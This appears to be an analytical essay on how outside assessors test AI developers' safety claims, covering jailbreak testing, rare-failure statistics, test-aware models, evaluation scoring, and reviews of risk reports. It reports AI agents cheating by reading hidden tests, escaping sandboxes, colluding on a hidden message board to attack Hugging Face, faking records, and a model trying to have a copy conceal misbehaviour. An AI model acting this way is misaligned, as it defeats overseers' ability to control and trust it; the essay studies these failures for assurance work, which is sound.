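Confirmation, or repeating a developer's test, is a good way to find mistakes, such as wrongly scored answers or a result that changes when the wording changes slightly. Repeating every test takes a lot of resources, so assessors more commonly concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. But if the questions were too easy, repeating the test faithfully will give the same reassuring result. An assessor might notice this problem by reviewing the method, although a review on paper won't catch errors that appear only when the test runs. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work, not how it works in practice.

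In a robustness assessment, assessors can find weaknesses that the developer never thought to test for. If they find none, the safeguard may be strong or the assessors may be poor attackers. One way to tell is to have them attack a second system with a known weakness. If they miss it, their failure to break the first system is only weak evidence that its safeguard is strong.

For the developer claiming 99%, it makes sense to repeat its test first and then attack the classifier. Repeating the test takes little effort and establishes whether the original figure was right. The attacks show how far that figure holds outside the developer's own set of questions.

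### What outside testers found in 2025 and 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, in part through voluntary collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 it compared two models released six months apart and needed about 40 times as much expert effort to get past the newer model's safeguards for certain kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks* reports that this took 10 minutes for the older model and seven hours for the newer one (Davies, 2025). Davies leads the institute's red team, which simulates attacks.

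The safeguards had clearly improved, yet UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Testers needed five hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a developer can't use a good result in biology to support a general claim about misuse. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack, so developers evidently have to build this protection deliberately.

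In 2026 the institute broke through the safeguards on the newest version of OpenAI's ChatGPT at the time and got hacking tips from it in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI said it tested the safeguards on its next major release, GPT-5.6, more intensively than those on any earlier model. It spent over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips on an automated search for *universal jailbreaks*, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests.

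Penligent, a security vendor, reports from OpenAI's system card that the institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the particular methods the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

OpenAI's statement was about how hard the company had tested, so this result doesn't contradict it. A developer can truthfully report a record amount of testing even if specialists can break the safeguard in an afternoon. An assessor should therefore ask for a claim about results, such as how long a skilled team took to break the safeguard after the last fix.

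In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four companies' flagship models against a standard set of attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 attacks assembled at random from known techniques and 500 assembled by experts. The researchers counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

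| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues compared the models with their own minimum standard, not with any claim by the developers. The standard requires a model to withstand attacks that other companies' products already resist. Grok and Gemini both failed it. Failing such a test is much stronger evidence against a safeguard than passing it is in its favour.

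GPT-5.6 Sol met FAR.AI's standard within weeks of the launch. UK AISI had broken GPT-5.6 in every round beforehand, but OpenAI had since blocked the reported attack methods. FAR.AI had also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and it says that meeting its standard doesn't guarantee a secure model. A customer who saw only the zeros in the table would probably trust the model too much.

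### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

For the most dangerous requests, a 1% failure rate may be far too high. Suppose the developer claims instead that its classifier fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 such requests. The assessor can use the same reasoning as for sampling approval records, but she needs many more trials.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, she needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

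(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3. The highest failure rate consistent with n clean trials is therefore about 3/n.

She needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If she runs 1,000 and sees no failures, she can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 333. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and as with approval records, she has to choose the number of trials before she starts.

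Software can run 30,000 trials quickly. An expert who spent 10 minutes on each would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Claims of this kind are therefore nearly always based on automated tests, which raises two further problems.

Automated trials may not be independent. Suppose a program produced the 30,000 requests by rewording 100 originals. If the classifier treats all versions of a request in much the same way, the assessor learns little more than she would from 100 trials, and 100 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 3%.

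The other problem is that another program usually decides whether each answer was harmful. If that program misses half of the harmful answers, 30,000 trials with none flagged can only support the claim that the rate of harmful answers is below 1 in 5,000. The assessor should have people check a sample of the program's decisions, as Timm and colleagues did.

The bound also applies only to the kind of request she sampled. If she sampled last year's customer traffic, few of the requests came from people trying to make weapons, so the bound doesn't measure how well the safeguards work against them.

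### Why the bound fails against an attacker who adapts

FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 show how much the failure rate depends on who chooses the attacks. About 6% of the attacks assembled at random from a pool of techniques were universal, compared with 77% of those that experts assembled from the same pool. An assessor who had run only the random attacks could have reported their success rate accurately and still badly understated what an expert could do.

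Similarly, for the two models with no failures, FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks show only that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are universal, by the rule of 3/n. An attacker needs just one universal jailbreak, but the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the random draw covered them evenly, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist without contradicting the result.

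Real attackers study each refusal, change their approach and concentrate on whatever came closest to working, rather than trying prompts at random. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that automates the discovery of universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. Once someone finds a reliable method, the failure rate for everyone who knows it may jump from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100%, and no number of earlier random trials can rule this out.

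When the concern is a determined attacker, a report is more useful if it states how much effort the safeguard withstood. Testing laboratories rate safes this way, by how many minutes they resist skilled people with specified tools. An assessor could write that three experienced testers found no universal jailbreak in 200 hours, and state what computing power and inside information they had. The developer can then compare that with the attackers it is worried about, since 200 hours of work might deter an impulsive individual but would be little obstacle to a government.

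The assessor should also state whether the developer could suspend the testers' accounts. Developers often exempt testers from suspension so that they can finish, but a real attacker who sends thousands of suspicious requests may lose access long before succeeding. Tests from exempt accounts evaluate only the classifier. To test the whole system, the assessor should have some testers use ordinary accounts without the monitoring team's knowledge.

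### Models that recognise a test

A classifier gives the same text the same score whether it comes from an assessor or a terrorist. But developers also rely on the model itself to refuse dangerous requests and to behave well when it works on its own, and a capable model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave differently in real use.

Apollo Research and OpenAI made an early measurement of this problem in their joint September 2025 study of training against scheming. In their tests, the training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

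The problem has continued in newer models. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared this behaviour. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of observed misbehaviour is therefore ambiguous unless the assessor has another way to find out what the model does when it sees no sign of a test.

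Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. During the July attack on Hugging Face, many of OpenAI's agents already had the answer they needed for their hacking evaluation, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents kept attacking to satisfy this check, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include. So an assessor can't assume that a model that recognises a test will always look safer than it is, or correct for this by adding a fixed margin.

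An assessor can remove clues that a model is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. She can also read the model's reasoning, provided the developer hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look innocent. METR credits OpenAI with refraining from such training. The best comparison is probably between the model's behaviour in tests and records of its ordinary work inside the company, but that requires much deeper access than assessors usually get before a release.

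### When the scoring decides the result

Two assessors can report very different results from the same test runs. In METR's June evaluation, the result depended on how the assessor treated cheating.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, for example, it obtained information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

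- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

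METR considers none of these a robust measurement. This matters because capability results determine which safeguards a framework requires. If a framework had required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, the developer could have avoided or triggered that requirement just by choosing a scoring rule.

Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for measuring whether a model can do a task without cheating. When the test is for a dangerous ability, the rule is lenient because it lowers the estimate of that ability. A model that gains access to a hidden test hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown some skill at getting around restrictions.

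Although the independent measurement was inconclusive, METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it rested partly on the developer's own figures.

Tests of misuse safeguards have similar problems. Under FAR.AI's definition, an attack that succeeded on 70% of requests in one field would not count as universal, even though it would be very useful to an attacker. Graders may also disagree about how to score an answer that leaves out one important step. The assessor and the developer should agree on the scoring rules before the test. If they meet a case that the rules don't cover, as METR did on an unusual scale, the assessor should publish the result under each reasonable rule.

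### OpenAI's isolation claim and the Hugging Face attack

Developers also need safeguards that protect outsiders from the models they are testing. OpenAI ran its agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. It also intended to isolate the agents from one another during most training and evaluation. In the hacking evaluation that led to the July attack, the company disabled some other safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so it relied heavily on the isolation.

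To let agents install software, OpenAI connected the agents' sandboxes to a shared internal service that could reach the internet. Agents exploited weaknesses in this service to leave each other messages and get online. An assessor reviewing the design could have asked what the supposedly separate sandboxes shared, then tried to pass a harmless message from one to another.

The isolation had failed well before July. OpenAI's technical report lists several warnings.

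| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
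| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the shared service | The company took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity connected with the shared service | The company stopped the evaluation and linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

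In June, the monitoring alerts reached the right people, but the evaluation continued. An assessor who checked only whether the alerts arrived would have passed the system. To find the failure, she would also have had to ask who could stop an evaluation and what evidence that person needed.

The July repairs lasted about a day. By 8 July agents had set up a new message board and found another way onto the internet. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but its agents looked for others, as any adaptive attacker would. If someone had tried to break out of the repaired system before the evaluations resumed, the company might have found the remaining weaknesses first.

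Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched. OpenAI's technical report therefore credits the company's own monitoring with a larger part in the discovery than the Los Angeles Times did, which reported that OpenAI had learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

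### What the outside investigators could establish

METR and Redwood Research sent three people to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

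These numbers show that the isolation did not work. They also show why a low failure rate for a single agent can be misleading. One agent set up the main board, and others learned from it how to get around the restrictions. An assessor who had tested 1,000 agents separately would have treated them as independent trials, but one agent's success in getting around the restrictions made the others more likely to succeed.

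Wijk and colleagues checked whether their evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, the company supplied 1,196 records found by a simple search for use of the message board. They then picked 100 messages at random and traced each back to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board.

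They could also explain much about why the attack happened. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and the attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

### What they could not establish

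The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the planned repairs. The investigators' report is therefore good evidence that the isolation failed in July, but no evidence that it works now. The investigators also didn't confirm OpenAI's own technical report, which they hadn't seen before publication.

The investigators couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone outside the company from recreating the situation to see whether the model would attack again or do something worse. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR had argued shortly before the investigation began that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse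 their training data.

Some of the evidence may also have been unreliable. Agents had faked entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records (about 7%). All the fakes the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but skilful fakes would be harder to find. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control of the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out.

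The investigators did much of their analysis with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They saw no specific case of lying but weren't confident they would have noticed one. A model from another developer, or one with no part in the incident, would have been a better choice for reviewing at least a sample of the records.

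OpenAI has since claimed, according to CyberScoop, that models could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the standard ChatGPT setup and instructions. It also ran its automatic review system on records from the incident and reported that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The outside investigators thought OpenAI's hacking classifiers, which were off during the evaluation, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was out of scope.

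An assessor could test the new claim by running the review system on a mixture of incident records and ordinary work, without telling the operators which was which. She would count the dangerous actions it missed and the harmless ones it flagged, because the word "many" doesn't give a rate. Even a hundredfold reduction, if it applied to a case like this one, could leave about seven attackers out of 700. She would also need to check what happens after a flag. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the on-call staff let the evaluation run.

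## Testing a developer's overall judgement of risk

Testing a classifier can show how often it fails, but a board deciding whether to keep a model in use also needs to know how much danger remains with all the safeguards in place. Developers answer that question with an argument, set out in a safety case or a risk report. A safety case covers a particular system and is ideally written before anyone uses it, while a risk report covers many models as they stood on a single date.

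Anthropic's risk reports usually describe overall risk in terms such as "very low" or "low", and the company's policy doesn't attach a probability to either. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had become dangerous, or which safeguards would then be enough. So the policy asks for a "strong argument" instead of relying on fixed safety levels, as earlier versions did. A reviewer has to judge how strong the argument is without an agreed method for scoring it.

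### Taking one argument apart

Suppose the developer with 40 internal deployments reports a low risk that someone will use its models to make a biological weapon. Its argument rests on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence a reviewer would want | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier runs on every service that offers the models | A complete list of services, with settings and live checks | Someone left a platform off the list |
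| The classifier stops most serious attackers | Attacks by skilled testers | Real attackers are better or more patient |
| Monitoring staff catch most of the attackers who get through | Logs, and the time staff took to respond to past cases | The logs don't record everything |
| Nobody can steal the models and run them without these protections | Security tests and access records | An employee copies the files |

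The reviewer has to compile this list herself, because a developer may scatter its claims over a hundred pages and leave some out. The claim about coverage is especially easy to omit. She then looks for the evidence behind each claim and notes where she has only the company's word for it.

Next, she assumes that each claim in turn is false and works out how the conclusion changes. In an invented example, one serious attacker in ten gets past the classifier, and monitoring misses one in ten of those. If the two defences fail independently, one attacker in 100 succeeds. If the classifier instead lets half of them through, one in 20 succeeds. That is five times as many, but monitoring still stops most of those who get past the classifier, and the developer might reasonably keep its rating.

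If the claim about coverage is false, the damage is greater, because an attacker on the forgotten platform doesn't face a classifier. If the setting that disabled the classifier also disabled the logs, monitoring staff see nothing either, and every attacker there gets through. Both defences in the argument then depend on the same setting, though they seemed separate.

This is roughly what happened on the platforms used by Anthropic's contractors. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though it still didn't rise above "low", as ai.rud.is noted. "Low" may well be right, but for those eleven months the rating has to rest on who the contractors were and what Anthropic found when it searched their conversations, not on the strength of the filters. A reviewer should point this out, because readers who see only that the rating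 is still "low" may assume the reasons for it haven't changed.

### Looking for what the report left out

Even if every claim in a report is true, the conclusion can be false because the developer overlooked a threat. METR found such an omission in the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR objected that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before fully automating it, and that this could contribute to the same danger. By November, the speed-up was the main thing METR and Anthropic were trying to measure.

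To find such gaps, a reviewer can imagine that a catastrophe happened even though every statement in the report was accurate, and then try to explain how. She can also compare the report with the company's internal records, if she has access to them. Anthropic had one of its own models, Mythos 5, do this for part of the August report, with access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes and began with a declaration of a conflict of interest, according to The Next Web. It described the text as candid and largely faithful, but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports".

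That section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but the mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test may perform or behave well on it for reasons that won't carry over to real use, which weakens every claim that depends on the test. A reader of the public report could hardly have discovered this without help. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, though a developer's own model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer with the same access.

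### When the conclusion is right and the argument is weak

A reviewer has to judge separately whether the report's evidence supports its conclusion and whether the conclusion is true. In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the February report hadn't shown it. Part of its criticism concerned a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of the survey, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. It recommended larger and better surveys, along with evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

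Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR published one review of the text it had originally received and another that took the expected changes into account. METR recommends the original review to readers. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still finds that the report doesn't adequately support its conclusion. Publishing both reviews is good practice, because if a developer can fix a report during the review and only the final version appears, readers never learn how weak the first one was.

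METR has been more positive about other Anthropic reports. In March 2026 it reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It found the evidence "generally clearly represented", but said some places needed more analysis (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)).

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that the same judgement would apply to future models within a stated scope. A reviewer who accepts the argument for those two models still has to check that scope. For instance, if the scope allows a later model to be much better at hiding its actions, the evidence from the earlier models may not cover it.

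### When Anthropic has to get an external review

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with it. Apparently, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide whether a report is significantly redacted.

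The Trust can request a review of all or part of a report, and the result may be public or private. The Trust didn't request one for the August report, and thezvi argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it should at minimum do so next time.

In a full review, Anthropic gives outside reviewers the report with only the redactions that the law or its legal rights require. It can divide the sections among several reviewers with different expertise, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. The policy sets four questions about the report and four about what Anthropic removed from the public version.

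| About the report | About the redactions |
|---|---|
| Does it contain enough information to assess the risks? | What did the company remove, in general terms, and how much? |
| How strong are the reasoning and analysis? | Does the reviewer agree with the reasons the company gave? |
| Does the reviewer disagree with any key claims, and why? | Do the redactions strike a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's? |
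| What would reduce the risk further? | Do any of them matter to the reviewer's disagreements with the report? |

Anthropic asks the reviewers for public comments within 30 days of receiving the report. Its executives have normally approved the report by then, so the reviewers can embarrass the company but can't stop a decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust see the report. It calls the practice "an experiment" because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

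### What the trigger leaves out

A heavily redacted report doesn't require a review if Anthropic concludes that none of the models in it crosses the research threshold. The August report was one example. A model that could replace scarce weapons experts wouldn't trigger a review unless it also crossed the research threshold. A lightly redacted report on a highly capable model wouldn't require a review either. This exemption makes some sense because any researcher could read and criticise the report, but nobody would be required to.

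Anthropic also publishes analyses of individual models between risk reports, for example when it releases one significantly more capable than its predecessors. The mandatory review applies only to risk reports, so a major new model could be in use for months before a reviewer had to examine Anthropic's analysis of it.

Anthropic announced in November that it had met its research threshold, but it based this partly on its expectations for future models. That makes the rule harder to apply, because external review depends on whether a risk report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold. Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, crosses it, and could therefore argue that its next report, due by mid-February 2027, needs no external review.

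That would be a strange result, since the policy says the threshold is intended to reflect the definition of a highly capable model. The policy reads more naturally as meaning that a company that has declared the threshold met should get the review. A table in the policy supports this reading, because it lists external review among the company's plans at that threshold without mentioning redactions. However, a footnote says the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Anthropic could settle the question in one sentence before it writes the report, and the Trust could make it irrelevant by requesting a review.

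### What METR disputed in the August report

On 5 November, 83 days after the August report came out, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research. The review was voluntary, so the 30-day period didn't apply. METR focused on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

Anthropic wrote in August that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was literally true, but most readers would probably have imagined a much lower number. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

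The missing figure was surely material in the accounting sense, because a reader deciding how much to worry about a threshold of 2 would want to know that the company's own figures implied 1.97.

METR nevertheless agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The two positions are compatible because the threshold is supposed to give early warning. A company can be improving its models twice as fast as before while those models still can't do much harm on their own. METR's other November report supports this, because METR understood that even by October AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. The faster pace matters more for how long the low rating will last, since at double speed a safety margin that would have lasted a year lasts only six months.

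METR said only that it was plausible Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

### How METR measured the speed-up

The second report is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and algorithmic progress, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. The two employees who worked most closely with METR met with it often and did some of the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

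METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The clearest evidence came from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had gained on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

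METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. An outsider with only public data would have had to leave out the most recent progress.

The policy's threshold requires as much progress in one year as Anthropic would expect in two years at the old rate. In the policy's example, the old rate multiplies a model's effective resources by 9 in a year, through three times the computing power and three times the efficiency. Two such years multiply them by 9 × 9, or 81. More generally, an acceleration factor of *k* gives 9ᵏ:

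| Acceleration factor | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 27-fold |
| 1.97 (METR's calculation from the August report) | 76-fold |
| 2 (the threshold) | 81-fold |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 470-fold |

The index doesn't measure effective resources directly, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the uncertainty. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the width of the interval, so even careful analysis of the existing data couldn't show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on.

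The result also depends on the period used for comparison. METR acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. But the estimate could soon be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

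Crossing the threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause of much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, without AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

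Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal Slack polls, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, an engineer who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

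METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might slow progress over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant ones, but it wasn't confident in this finding because its view had changed several times as more detailed information arrived. A reviewer limited to 30 days might have reported one of the earlier views.

### What the redactions keep readers from checking

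METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers can check some parts of METR's argument much better than others. They can look at the benchmark scores and debate the choice of baseline, but they can see only part of the case for attributing 80% of the speed-up to AI. The analysis of bottlenecks is largely missing, as thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and so are Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Those forecasts became more important five days later, when Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from such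 models.

METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR saw the evidence and takes no payment from developers, so relying on its judgement is different from relying on Anthropic's. But other researchers can't repeat the analysis, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a reader who trusts METR completely can't tell whether another expert would have interpreted that evidence the same way.

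Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence of the redactions. He conceded that they would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off but said it was still weighing the pros and cons, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis.

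The worry about a road map is reasonable. If a training method had doubled the pace of research, publishing it in a safety report would be a serious mistake. But commercial secrecy and public safety are both reasons to make the same redactions here, so an outsider can't tell which one led to a given redaction. McCandlish's position adds to the difficulty because, as Responsible Scaling Officer, he is also one of the people who can decide that a risk report is redacted heavily enough to need an external review.

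Not every assessment has this problem. METR also examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could state that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The causes of faster research are probably more sensitive than most of what METR studied for that report.

Developers could protect such secrets and still let someone check the work. A second assessor, with the same access and no part in the first assessment, could read the unredacted report and publish a one-page statement of whether she agreed with each main conclusion. This would reveal almost nothing new to competitors. The terms for full external review in Anthropic's policy would also help, because reviewers would have to say whether they agreed with the company's reasons for each kind of redaction.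 They could not disclose confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns.

thezvi goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Legislators could then read the evidence, but they would need experts to help them interpret it, and every extra reader would make a leak more likely.

### Whether a judgement of risk can receive formal assurance

The claim that "the remaining risk is low" doesn't meet the accountants' requirement for reliable criteria, because nobody has agreed what counts as low, which threats a report must cover, or how much evidence each claim needs. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. Writing about version 3.0, thezvi argues more bluntly that the policy relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", and that Anthropic can change it at any time, so its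 central principle is trust (thezvi).

Even a criterion more exact than "low" leaves much room for judgement, as the disagreement over the research threshold shows. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the public version with Anthropic's policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In July, colleagues with far more access had leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Cotra's later date may explain some of the difference, but the policy also leaves people to decide what counts as the old rate of progress and how plausible it must be that AI caused the change.

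If developers defined "low" risk as less than a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, everyone would know what the word meant, but nobody could measure whether a model met the standard. Even if the true chance were 5% a year, there would be a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of five years without a catastrophe, so such a record would be weak evidence that the rating had been right.

Others would say that formal assurance is the wrong thing to ask for. People often act on expert opinion, such as a surgeon's estimate of the chance that an operation will succeed. They need a competent expert with no stake in the answer who explains the reasoning and says how sure she is. A board arguably learns more from METR's estimate of "about 2, but perhaps 1.3 or 3" than from an accountant's clean opinion, because it can see how uncertain the estimate is. Waiting for agreed criteria would leave everyone with only the developer's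 word.

Experts can be confidently wrong. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR deserves credit for publishing a result it hadn't expected. But these mistaken expectations also show how little even well-informed people can tell from outside, which is a reason to discount opinions from reviewers who have seen only the public report.

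One way to hold experts accountable for their judgement is to score their predictions. A reviewer might give an 80% chance that a developer's next model will pass a particular test by June. If her confidence is well judged, about 40 of every 50 predictions she makes at that level should come true. Catastrophes are too rare to score, so a good record wouldn't prove her right about them, but a bad record would be a good reason to choose a different reviewer.

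The case against formal assurance for the whole judgement is convincing for now, but assurance on parts of a risk report may still be possible. Accountants already divide up a similar problem when they examine financial forecasts. They can give an opinion on whether the company calculated the forecast properly from its assumptions, and limited assurance on whether those assumptions are a reasonable basis for it, without promising that the forecast will come true.

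An assurance practitioner could check that a risk report covers every model in scope, reports all the relevant tests and matches the company's internal records. She could have caught the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no" in February. If she had seen the private report, she could also have objected to the phrase "less than a factor of 2". She would leave the rating itself to a specialist, who would sign a separate opinion.

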